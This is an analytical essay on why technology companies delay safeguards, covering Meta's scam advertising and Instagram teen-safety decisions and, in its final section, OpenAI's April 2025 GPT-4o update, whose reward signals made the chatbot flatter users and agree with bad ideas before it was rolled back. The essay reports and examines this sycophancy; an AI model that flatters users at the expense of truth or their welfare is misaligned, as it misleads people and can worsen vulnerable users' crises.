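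That comparison counts only Meta's own money. It includes victims' losses only to the extent that a regulator might make Meta pay for them, even though Meta's safety staff estimated in 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. In 2022 the company had told staff to focus on fraudsters who posed as celebrities or big brands, because those scams could upset public figures and advertisers, who could do Meta much more damage than pensioners who had lost their savings.

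The documents also show that Meta weighed lost revenue when deciding whether to act against suspicious advertisers. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted them could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Fortune (2025) reports that when enforcement staff proposed shutting down fraudulent accounts, Meta wanted assurance that its growth teams would not object "given the revenue impact".

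Meta calls the documents selective. Its spokesman denied that the company acts only when forced and said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also reported that users' complaints about scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The manager who set out the limit also noted that it covered legitimate advertisements that Meta blocked by mistake. Such mistakes are a good reason not to ban every advertiser who looks suspicious. In reply to a lawsuit, Meta argued that it had never promised the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

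Meta could have done more to stop scam advertising than it did. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. The company says the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had asked for greater efforts against scams everywhere. In October 2026, Rhode Island sued Meta, alleging that it had profited from scam advertisements and helped to create them (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026).

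### Competitors who launch first

Safety testing takes time, and a competitor can use that time to win customers. If a company tests and its competitors don't, the loss of those customers is part of C.

Suppose two identical companies could each add the $10 million safeguard, and a company that adds it alone launches late and loses $30 million in business to the other. Suppose also that early evidence has raised the probability of harm to one half, so that each company expects to lose $25 million without the safeguard. Each then loses $10 million if both add it and an expected $25 million if neither does. If only one adds it, that company loses $40 million, while its rival gains $30 million in business, loses an expected $25 million to the harm and comes out $5 million ahead. Each company therefore does better by skipping the safeguard whatever the other does, so neither adds it. A rule requiring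 both to add it would leave each $15 million better off. Companies sometimes ask for something like this, and Meta has called on its rivals to match its own limits.

How much a late launch costs a company depends on whether customers who choose a rival come back. On social media, an early lead tends to grow because people value a platform more when others use it. When Bursztyn and colleagues told students that everyone else taking part at their university had been offered money to leave, the average value students placed on their own accounts dropped by 29% for TikTok and 21% for Instagram. This effect should be weaker for AI companies, since a chatbot is about as useful to someone whose friends don't use it. But Schneier on Security predicts that people will stay with AI assistants for another reason, because an assistant that has learned the details of someone's life is hard to replace,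 and some users regard theirs as a friend. Vykhrest notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, which must have made a few weeks of extra testing look expensive to its competitors.

### Short deadlines and missing credit

The analysis so far treats the company as a single decision-maker that adds up all its future losses. In practice, a manager makes the decision, and that manager's bonus or promotion may depend on results over the next quarter or year. The company pays for a safeguard immediately, while a lawsuit might take five years. If only a fifth of the company's expected $5 million loss would fall within the manager's bonus or promotion year, the manager weighs a $1 million loss against a $10 million safeguard. A 2025 Meta document records a milder short-term concern, that cutting scam revenue abruptly could upset the company's business projections.

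A manager who pays for prevention also has little evidence that it helped. With p at 0.1, the harm would not have occurred nine times out of ten even without the safeguard, and the tenth time looks the same because the safeguard worked. A manager who waits saves $10 million and usually looks right. If the harm does occur, the same manager may lead the emergency response and be praised for it.

Repenning and Sterman (2001) took the title of *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* from a remark by an engineer at a car company. In more than a dozen case studies of organisations in industries such as cars, chemicals and telecommunications, they found that firms can get stuck in a feedback loop. When a team falls behind its targets, its staff can work harder, or they can improve the process so that fewer things go wrong, which takes months to show results. Under pressure,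 they skip maintenance and training to get more done. Output rises at once, and the team has a "grace period" before the skipped maintenance causes problems. Then breakdowns increase, the team falls further behind, and it has even less time for prevention.

When managers apply pressure and output rises, they often wrongly conclude that the staff had been slacking, so when output falls again months later they apply more pressure. Meanwhile the company promotes people who rescue failing projects, and those people tend to favour others like themselves. Repenning and Sterman call the result the capability trap.

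A safety team could fall into the same trap if answering complaints left it no time to fix the features that cause them. Meta's scam documents describe a similar situation in which, by 2023, the company was putting so much into AI and virtual reality that it told safety staff to limit their use of its computers and just "keep the lights on". That year, staff estimated that Meta received about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging users and ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. Meta says it has since greatly increased its staff working on scam advertising.

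A company can stay in this trap even when it bears the loss itself. At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, a team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the wasteful burning of butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known about the problem and how to solve it for eight years. The waste was certain (p was 1) and BP was paying for it (s was close to 1), but nobody had acted. Fines and damages may therefore fail to produce early safeguards if a company's staff have no time for prevention.

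Escaping the trap usually makes results worse before it makes them better. Maintenance costs at Lima rose by 30% in the first six months of its improvement programme, but the average pump eventually ran for 58 months between failures, up from 12. At the chemical company Du Pont, plants that adopted a similar programme cut their direct maintenance costs by 20% on average, while costs rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. The plants that chose to join may already have had better managers. Factories can also measure prevention more easily than safety teams can, because broken pumps are easy to count, while a safety team may never learn that it prevented a suicide.

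### When it makes sense to wait

There is a good case for waiting when a harm is uncertain and a fix is easy to add later. In the original example, there is a 90% chance that the harm would never happen and the $10 million safeguard would be unnecessary. Suppose the company launches without the safeguard, watches closely, and adds it if the harm appears. Let h be the harm done before the fix arrives. Society's expected cost is then p × (h + C), which is lower than C as long as h is below $90 million. Since the full harm was $500 million, even a company that cared about its users as much as itself would be right to wait if it could fix the problem before about 18% of the damage was done.

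A company that waits also learns which safeguards it needs. OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its language models in June 2020, and after about two years it reported that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". If it had delayed release until it had a defence against every danger its staff could imagine, it would have spent much of that effort on the wrong dangers.

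OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* draws a principle called iterative deployment from this experience. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious uses. It now expects AI to improve in a series of steps, and argues that releasing each system helps the company learn how to make the next one safe and gives society time to adapt. But it also says that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised, and that it may restrict a riskier system to trusted users or controlled settings.

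According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post biases the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This seems a fair worry about how a company under commercial pressure would apply the principle, even though the post recommends acting early.

Gradual release works well for harms that are small, reversible and quickly detected. If a chatbot starts giving bad recipes, users will complain, the company can fix the problem within days, and the damage is some wasted food. Testing every recipe beforehand would be a poor use of a safety team's time.

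Reactive safety works badly when a single failure is grave or permanent, such as a suicide, which a company cannot undo by withdrawing an update. It also works badly when harm stays hidden, as it can in private chats, because the harm grows for as long as nobody notices. Rapid growth makes both problems worse. A product that gains 100 million users in two months can do a lot of damage before anyone finishes a careful study of its first users.

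A later fix may also cost more than an early one. Vykhrest calls retrofitting safety "exponentially costlier" and less effective, but gives no figures. If the later fix cost ten times as much, waiting would never save the company money in the example, however quickly it noticed the harm. Ten times seems too high for an ordinary filter, but it is more plausible for a companion app whose users have grown attached to a character, because the risky feature may by then be the reason they pay.

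A company also has a reason of its own to overuse the argument, because it bears only a tenth of the harm that occurs while it waits. With the same numbers, the company would gain from waiting as long as h stayed below $900 million, ten times society's limit. Outsiders should therefore ask what a company is doing to keep h small.

One answer is to release a product to few people at first. The invented chatbot that recommended crash diets, for example, would give about 50 dangerous replies a day at full scale, but only about one every two days if the company offered it to 1% of users. Staff would need longer to measure the rate, but over 100 days about 50 people would receive a dangerous reply instead of 5,000.

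## How product metrics decide which safeguards ship

A company can usually estimate within weeks how much engagement a safeguard will lose it. Large apps constantly track figures such as daily users, time spent and return visits. Their staff try out changes in A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users a changed product and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. The method is sound, and drug trials work in much the same way, but an A/B test usually measures the engagement lost to a safeguard far more precisely than the benefit to users, and that can decide whether the safeguard ships.

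### From proposal to decision

Suppose the safety team at a social network proposes to hide messages from strangers until the recipient chooses to see them. Engineers build the feature and give it to a random group of users for a few weeks. Time spent on the network falls by 1%, and the drop is almost certainly real. In the test group, 28 users suffer a serious harm such as blackmail, compared with 34 in an equally large group without the feature, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

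The growth team, whose job is to get more people to use the app more often, objects that the company would take a sure loss for an unproven benefit. The executive in charge can cancel the feature, ask for more evidence, or release it as a tool that users have to find and turn on.

Nobody in this invented meeting has to be callous or dishonest, and the growth team has read the results correctly. The test was big enough to detect a small change in time spent, but much too small to detect a change in a rare harm.

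### Why the test favours engagement

A test needs more users when the effect is small compared with the ordinary differences between people. Analysts commonly accept a 5% chance of finding an effect where there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of finding one that is real (the power). With those settings, the number of users needed in each group is about

15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)²

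The figures below are illustrative. Suppose people spend an average of 30 minutes a day on the app, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes because some barely open it and others stay for hours. To detect a 1% change, or 0.3 minutes, a test needs about 280,000 users in each group. For a harm that either happens to a user or doesn't, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the rate. If the harm affects about one user in 10,000, the standard deviation is close to 0.01, which is far larger than the difference the test has to detect.

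| Change to detect | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Time spent falls by 1%, from 30 minutes a day to 29.7 | 280,000 |
| A harm rises from 1.0 to 1.2 per 10,000 users | 4.3 million |
| The same harm rises by 1%, from 1.00 to 1.01 per 10,000 | 1.6 billion |
| The share of users who report an unwanted sexual advance falls from 13% to 12% | 17,000 |

In a test with 280,000 users in each group, a company would have only about an 11% chance of detecting the difference between 1.0 and 1.2 harmed users per 10,000. If the app had 500 million users, that difference would mean 10,000 more people harmed over a period as long as the test. A feature that caused this much harm would probably pass the test, and a safeguard that prevented the same amount would probably show no detectable benefit.

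The last row of the table shows that this is only partly an excuse. Some harms are common enough that a moderate-sized survey can detect a change in them. A company with a billion users can also run a test with 4.3 million people in each group, or count a more frequent event that tends to precede the harm, such as messages from strangers that the recipient blocks. Time spent has an advantage over harm as a metric mainly because the app records it automatically, whereas somebody has to decide to measure harm and pay for the measurement. A test lasting a few weeks will also miss an eating disorder that takes months to develop.

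Companies can block product changes that worsen safety by more than a set limit. Meta's limits appear in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by six school districts that are suing Meta and other social media companies. The brief quotes internal documents and sworn testimony selected by the districts' lawyers, and its conclusions are allegations. The districts allege that Meta allowed a change to its ranking software to worsen a safety measure by up to 0.24% for teenagers but only 0.1% for users in general. Meta's expert agreed that this could plausibly protect teenagers less than it should.

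The limit for teenagers may be loose because they are a smaller group, so their results vary more by chance and a tight limit would block many harmless changes. But a loose limit also lets real losses through. Ten changes that each made results 0.24% worse could all pass their tests and together make results about 2.4% worse.

### Private accounts on Instagram

The best-documented dispute between a safety team and a growth team concerns whether teenagers' Instagram accounts should be private by default. According to the districts' brief, Meta executive Guy Rosen wrote to Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, in August 2018 that strangers looking up a girl and messaging her was "where all the bad stuff happens".

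In autumn 2019 Instagram's researchers interviewed users in Los Angeles, almost all of whom thought that younger users and new users should start with private accounts. The lead researcher recommended making every teenager's account private by default and limiting who could tag them, mention them or add them to group messages. Meta then asked its growth team how this would affect growth and engagement. The team predicted that it would "smash engagement", and Meta postponed the decision.

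Researchers raised it again in March 2020, suggesting that Instagram either make all new teenagers' accounts private or invite teenagers to choose a private account, with the second option carrying less risk to engagement. The growth team forecast that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year if it made the accounts private by default. In April the company told its researchers that it would not create new default settings for private accounts. The districts allege that managers also asked the researchers for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made".

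The researchers then wrote an internal note in favour of the existing settings, arguing that new defaults would keep new users from forming good connections with people they didn't know. This is a real concern, since some teenagers do find friends or an audience that way, but it did not decide the matter if the districts have the order of events right.

Rare harms and small samples can't explain this decision, because Meta had estimated the benefit as well as the loss of teenage users. By the districts' account, it knew that private accounts would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. Based on the growth team's forecast, that is roughly 1,300 unwanted interactions in the first year for each teenage user the company avoided losing.

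The districts multiply the daily figure by 365 and allege that a year's delay allowed 1.9 billion unwanted interactions between adults and minors. That total is less reliable than the daily estimate because it is based on every day being the same. "Unwanted" also presumably covers nuisance messages as well as sexual approaches. But even if only one in a hundred interactions was serious, the default would have prevented 54,000 serious interactions a day.

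In August 2020 the proposal reached Meta's leaders again. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching it. Only the growth team opposed it, forecasting a loss of 2.2% of teenage daily users within five years. Meta did not launch the default that year.

Instagram introduced a partial version in 2021. In March it limited messages from adults. It also preselected private accounts on the sign-up screen for new users under 16 in the US (under 18 in some other countries), though they could change the setting before they started using the app. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said in the Anchorage Daily News article *As Meta chased younger users for Facebook and Instagram* that eight in ten young people kept the private setting in the company's tests. The bigger weakness was probably that the setting applied only to new accounts. Teenagers under 16 who were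 already on Instagram got a notification encouraging them to switch.

One employee complained that the change had badly hurt teenage engagement and had "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics", the company's measures of abuse. The safeguard may have done little, or those measures may have been unable to detect its effect.

In a survey that summer, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances there in the previous seven days. The districts present this as a sign that the partial version had failed, but the survey can't show that because it covered old accounts as well as new ones and asked about advances from anyone, including other teenagers. There is better evidence from February 2022, when staff found that teenagers were still getting message requests from adults they had no connection with, partly because the block did not cover accounts whose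 age Meta could not predict.

Teen Accounts, introduced in September 2024, made teenagers' existing accounts private too. According to Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), a teenager with a private account has to accept each new follower, and only accepted followers can see or interact with the teenager's posts. The safeguard lag, counted from Rosen's email, was about two and a half years for the partial version and six years for the full one.

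Meta replies that plaintiffs' lawyers have used "cherry-picked quotes" to mislead the public, and that the full record will show it consistently put teenagers' safety ahead of growth. It cites private accounts as a protection it introduced even though they might reduce engagement. A fuller record might well reveal other reasons for hesitating, such as doubt that private accounts would stop adults who pose as children, and this could change how the company's motives look. It would not change the length of the delay, because Meta's own list of protections gives the same years as the districts do. Meta also agrees that growth was at stake.

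### Hidden like counts

Instagram's experiment with like counts shows how a company can treat a safeguard when it has measured both the benefit and the drawbacks and finds the benefit harder to value. The number of likes under a post lets teenagers compare their popularity with everyone else's. In 2019 Instagram announced a test that showed the number only to the person who had posted. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a Harvard discussion paper, uses documents that Frances Haugen disclosed to reconstruct what happened next.

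Hiding like counts reduced Instagram's revenue by an estimated 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 points, so the true loss could have been anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 2%. Ad clicks fell by about 0.9%, and that estimate is more certain. Users cared less about likes and noticed good effects on themselves and others. They also found it harder to pick out popular posts, and one user complained of no longer knowing which jokes were worth reading.

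The internal research team tentatively recommended a launch on Instagram but called it "a judgment call". The districts' brief quotes employees who were much more confident, including one who thought hiding likes was among the clearest things the company could do for users' well-being. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* reports that Meta has long maintained the results were inconclusive. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a benefit. The tests gave good evidence that people compared likes less often, but weaker evidence that this improved anyone's mental health.

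The team had planned to launch hidden like counts in March 2020. After a review with Zuckerberg in February, staff wrote that Instagram would need stronger evidence that the feature was important. Instagram released it in May 2021 as a setting that users had to turn on, saying that some people benefited from not seeing likes and others found it annoying. That is a fair argument for giving people a choice, but Instagram could have offered the same choice with the counts hidden by default.

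Facebook dropped its version. Teenagers there responded much as they did on Instagram, but older users hardly worried about likes, and teenagers made up only about 5% of Facebook's users. An average across all users can hide a benefit like this. If a safeguard helps one teenager in ten and nobody else, and teenagers are 5% of users, it helps only one user in 200. Analysts who want to know whether a change protects teenagers have to measure its effect on them separately, and the company has to give that result weight when deciding whether to ship the change.

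### The break reminder that almost nobody turned on

In 2021 Instagram also introduced Take a Break, which suggests that people stop after a long session. The team wanted to test turning it on by default for new teenage users. According to the districts, it could not, because leaders regarded such a default as a "one-way door", meaning that withdrawing it after launch would look bad.

Safeguards can be harder to test than ordinary features. If an ordinary feature does badly in a test, the company drops it and few people notice. But if managers believe they could never drop a safeguard, even a small trial looks dangerous to them, so the company never collects the evidence that might justify making it the default.

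Take a Break therefore launched as a user tool, although staff had predicted that fewer than 1% of teenagers would use it. Platformer reports that George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on teenagers' well-being at Instagram in 2022 and 2023, testified in 2026 that 0.165% of teenagers had enabled it. When he brought up the low numbers, his manager reportedly told him not to worry, because the team existed partly to protect the company against lawsuits.

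Meta had said in its announcement that it was encouraged that more than 90% of the teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. Even if accurate, that figure is of almost no use to parents because it leaves out teenagers who never set a reminder. If 0.165% of teenagers turn a reminder on and 90% of those keep it, about three teenagers in 2,000 are using it.

Other optional safeguards did little better. Stone supplied the figure for private accounts in the table below. The other figures, except Volichenko's, come from the districts' brief.

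| Safeguard on Instagram | Setting at the start | Share who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder to take a break | Off | 0.165% of teenagers (Volichenko); 0.45% of users (the districts) |
| Quiet Mode, which limits notifications | Off | 0.26% of users |
| Parental supervision | Off | 0.38% of young users |
| Hidden like counts | Off | 3.48% of young users |
| Private account at sign-up | On | About 80% of young people in tests |

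The comparison is not quite fair, because everybody who joined saw the privacy option, while the other settings were in menus that many people never opened. Teenagers may also prefer privacy to interruptions. But the gap is so large that preference is unlikely to explain all of it, and a manager would be wrong to take 0.165% as proof that teenagers don't want reminders.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, told a jury in August 2026 that the reminder was "designed to fail". He compared it to an airbag that drivers have to switch on each time they get into the car (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). A week later Meta settled with the states suing it and agreed to turn on break reminders and hide like counts for teenagers by default.

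### Goals, reviews and pay

Béjar led the engineering teams responsible for users' safety at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021. He told the jury that performance reviews and pay for people who worked on user-facing products depended mostly on how many users those products had and how long the users stayed. "In that context, safety was an afterthought," he said. His testimony helps explain why a growth team's forecast had so much influence.

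Metrics affect staffing as well as bonuses. Béjar told senators in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023) that Meta uses them to decide how many people work in a department. A team working on a problem that has no metric therefore has trouble getting the staff who might measure it. At the trial, he gave the example of children under 13, whom Instagram officially bans. He said the company had no goals or metrics for checking the ages of users it suspected were too young, even though it had sophisticated tools for detecting fake accounts.

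The districts cite Instagram targets of 40 minutes a day per user in 2023, rising to 46 in 2026. A product manager responsible for reaching 46 minutes would have an obvious reason to oppose a break reminder that worked. Anyone could respond to these goals this way without disliking safety, and probably without discussing it.

Béjar testified for the states and left Meta in 2021, so his testimony is better evidence of how the company worked then than of how it pays people now. Meta rejects the states' claims, and its lawyer told the jury that the company believes it has a responsibility to act on teenagers' mental health. A company could also tie pay to safety, but whether that helped would depend on the measure it chose. Employees might improve the measure without making the product safer, just as a chatbot trained on users' approval may learn to please users instead of helping them.

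### Counting removals and asking users

Social media companies have tended to judge their safety work by how they handle posts that break their rules. According to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (2024), a campaign group, in 2023 Meta found 87.8% of the bullying and harassment content it removed before any user reported it. That figure is a share of the content Meta dealt with, not of all the bullying on its apps.

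If a platform has 1,000 bullying posts, its software might find 88 and users might report 12, leaving 900 that nobody finds. The company can truthfully announce that it caught 88% of the posts found before anyone reported them. If it then makes the reporting form so tiresome that users report only six, its score rises to 94% and people are worse off. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* acknowledges that software has trouble detecting bullying because it is so personal, which is why the company also relies on user reports.

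Prevalence is a better measure, because it includes posts that the company missed. Meta estimates it as the percentage of all views that are of content that breaks its rules. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021) included Meta's first published prevalence figures for bullying and announced that the accounting firm EY would audit the company's metrics. Such an audit can establish that Meta calculated a number correctly, but not that the number describes what people go through.

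Prevalence is much lower than the exposure users report. Meta estimated publicly that at most 0.05% of views were of content that broke its rules on suicide and self-harm. In its internal survey in 2021, 6.7% of respondents had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to do so on Instagram in the previous week. The two numbers are compatible, although the districts treat the gap as evidence of deception. If everyone looked at 140 posts a week, and one view in 2,000 was of such a post, about 7% of people would see at least one.

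A reader who sees only the 0.05% figure could easily conclude that one person in 2,000 is affected. Prevalence also doesn't show how the views are distributed. If 1,000 people each look at 140 posts, prevalence is 0.05% whether 70 people each see one post about self-harm or a single depressed girl sees 70.

Prevalence also leaves out harm that doesn't break a rule. When Béjar ran Facebook's reporting tools, well over 90% of the problems people reported did not technically violate its policies. In half of the cases teenagers described as most intense, outsiders could see nothing wrong with the content. Anchorage Daily News reports that after his 16-year-old daughter shared a clip about cars on Instagram, someone commented that she belonged in the kitchen. The remark upset her badly, but he judged it far from breaking the rules.

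Asking users avoids this problem. The 2021 survey, which Béjar had helped bring about, went to a random sample of Instagram users. According to Instagram's slides, which became public in a 2024 court filing, each person answered questions about five of 22 possible problems, and anyone who had experienced one in the past week could say where it happened and how it felt. Of the unwanted sexual advances, 93.8% came from strangers, and more than two-thirds arrived in direct messages.

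The slides also show why survey results need careful interpretation. About 52% of respondents had experienced at least one of the problems they were asked about. Béjar told the Senate that 51% of users had a negative experience every week, which is less alarming than it sounds because the 22 problems in the survey included seeing too many advertisements and having the app freeze. The survey also undercounted people who had any of the 22 problems, because no respondent was asked about all of them.

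Even the findings about sexual advances depend on how researchers handle the answers. The research team first estimated 24.4% for users aged 13 to 15, then revised the figure to 13%. Instagram knew the ages of only the 67.5% of respondents who finished the survey, and those who gave up may have had different experiences. The survey also deliberately lets respondents decide what counts as an unwanted advance, so a rise could reflect changing attitudes as well as worse behaviour.

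Surveys can still give an A/B test a result that matters to users, which counts of removals cannot. Instagram withheld the safety and well-being features it introduced in the first half of 2021 from one group of users, and surveyed that group alongside everyone else. The researchers planned to collect enough answers to detect a difference of one percentage point. People who had the new features reported disturbing violence and trouble posting less often, but reported more concern about their privacy. The company could have shown its leaders results like these alongside every forecast from the growth team.

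Béjar says Instagram gave the survey project more resources but did not adopt all of his team's recommendations for regular measurement, public reporting and goals. Stone says user surveys have informed Meta's safety work, including a tool that warns people before they post a comment that may offend. MLex's *US state AGs push back on Meta arguments* (2025) reports that more than two dozen state attorneys general accused the company of promoting its prevalence figures while suppressing the survey. *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, let the states' case proceed without deciding whether any particular statement had deceived the public.

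Béjar wants regulators to make companies publish each quarter the share of teenagers who received unwanted sexual advances, perhaps alongside their financial results. Executives could not easily ignore this number, but they would also have a reason to soften the survey questions. Somebody outside the company would have to set the wording and choose the sample. They would also have to contact people who had closed their accounts, or a company could improve its score by driving away its unhappiest users.

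## How a chatbot update passes review

Instagram's A/B tests could miss a rare harm because they included too few people. Chatbot companies have a further problem. Users may enjoy behaviour that harms them, in which case a test of what users like counts the harm as a success. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of truth or their welfare. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an unusually detailed account of how it had passed review.

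### How reward signals shape a chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains each update. The company starts with a model that can already produce text and trains it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, software scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

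The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

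Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. The older signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs count for 40% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.68 to 0.66. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The flattering answer takes the lead once thumbs count for about 43%, even though the older signal still has more weight at that point.

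John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, suggested that sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, as reported in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025). A stranger judging the reply about the business plan would have no reason to enjoy the praise.

The thumbs data may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

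### Four checks before release

OpenAI put updates through four kinds of check. The results in the table come from OpenAI's own account and from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

| Check | What it covered | Did OpenAI call it blocking? | Result for the April update |
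|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, personality and general usefulness | No | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked with it | No | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly dangerous help for malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | Yes | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
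| Small A/B tests | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | No | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, but had not made that work part of its release process. It did test for hallucination and deception, though mainly to track progress. A sycophancy test was clearly feasible, because its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

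OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the ratings in the A/B test added little independent evidence that users were better off. Return visits can also mislead, because a man who wrongly believes that ChatGPT has helped him discover a revolutionary formula will probably come back.

### Why the testers' unease did not stop the launch

OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company weighed their unease against good scores and satisfied users and chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

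Three employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a more specific account of the warning. They said that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion never reached the formal review. If so, the review missed the most useful information its testers had.

Lambert is sympathetic to OpenAI. New models often feel odd in ways that are hard to pin down, and the company had perhaps hundreds of measurements that looked good. Researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. A rule that let any uneasy tester veto a launch would block many good updates.

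But OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days to test whether the unease was justified. Staff could have given the old and new versions 500 prompts in which people describe bad ideas, then counted how often each version praised the ideas. A rise from 20% to 30% would be very unlikely to happen by chance. A test this small can detect flattery because flattery, unlike blackmail, is common.

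### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery. It began a full rollback on 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

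OpenAI responded quickly because anyone could see the fault and share a screenshot of it. But the company went back to a version from late March that was also too sycophantic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged this when he wrote that the last couple of updates had that problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

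OpenAI's leaders had been warned in March, when people emailed them about incredible conversations with a chatbot, saying it understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked his staff to look into it. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. The safeguard lag was about five months, counted from those emails, whereas users had gotten the April update withdrawn in a weekend.

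The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases don't establish that sycophancy caused each crisis, since some of the people might have become ill anyway. Silberling (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o remained available until February 2026, when it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

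### What OpenAI promised and what it published

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- add sycophancy tests to the release process;
- give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try an "alpha" version first;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more carefully that models follow the Model Spec;
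- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI acted on sycophancy first. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, describes how researchers scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. The default model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). A model should do well on a score it was trained on, so early A/B tests in real conversations are more convincing. In those tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

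When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it was still working on reliable tests for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that staff later ran new tests on the August version. Only 51% of its answers on emotional reliance, and 27% of those in conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, complied with company policy. For a version released on 3 October, the figures were 98% and 93%.

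OpenAI built the tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the low scores don't measure how the model performs in ordinary conversations. But they do show that a model with serious weaknesses passed review three months after the company promised stricter reviews. The weaknesses were probably fixable, since the better version came out seven weeks later.

That October, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. The next table uses results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026). Each figure is the share of answers that complied with policy in deliberately difficult simulated conversations.

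| Model | Weakest result on these harms, compared with the previous version | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Slightly worse on mental health and emotional reliance | Released, with further investigation |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Self-harm fell from 92.0% to 91.1% | Released, with monitoring |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Emotional reliance fell from 99.5% to 96.3%, which could be chance | Released, with monitoring |
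| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Self-harm fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, which is unlikely to be chance | Released, with monitoring |

The August 2026 result means the share of answers breaking OpenAI's self-harm policy tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. The model still did better than GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 83.9% on the same test at its launch in May. OpenAI also said it saw no increase in bad answers about self-harm when it tried the new model on real users.

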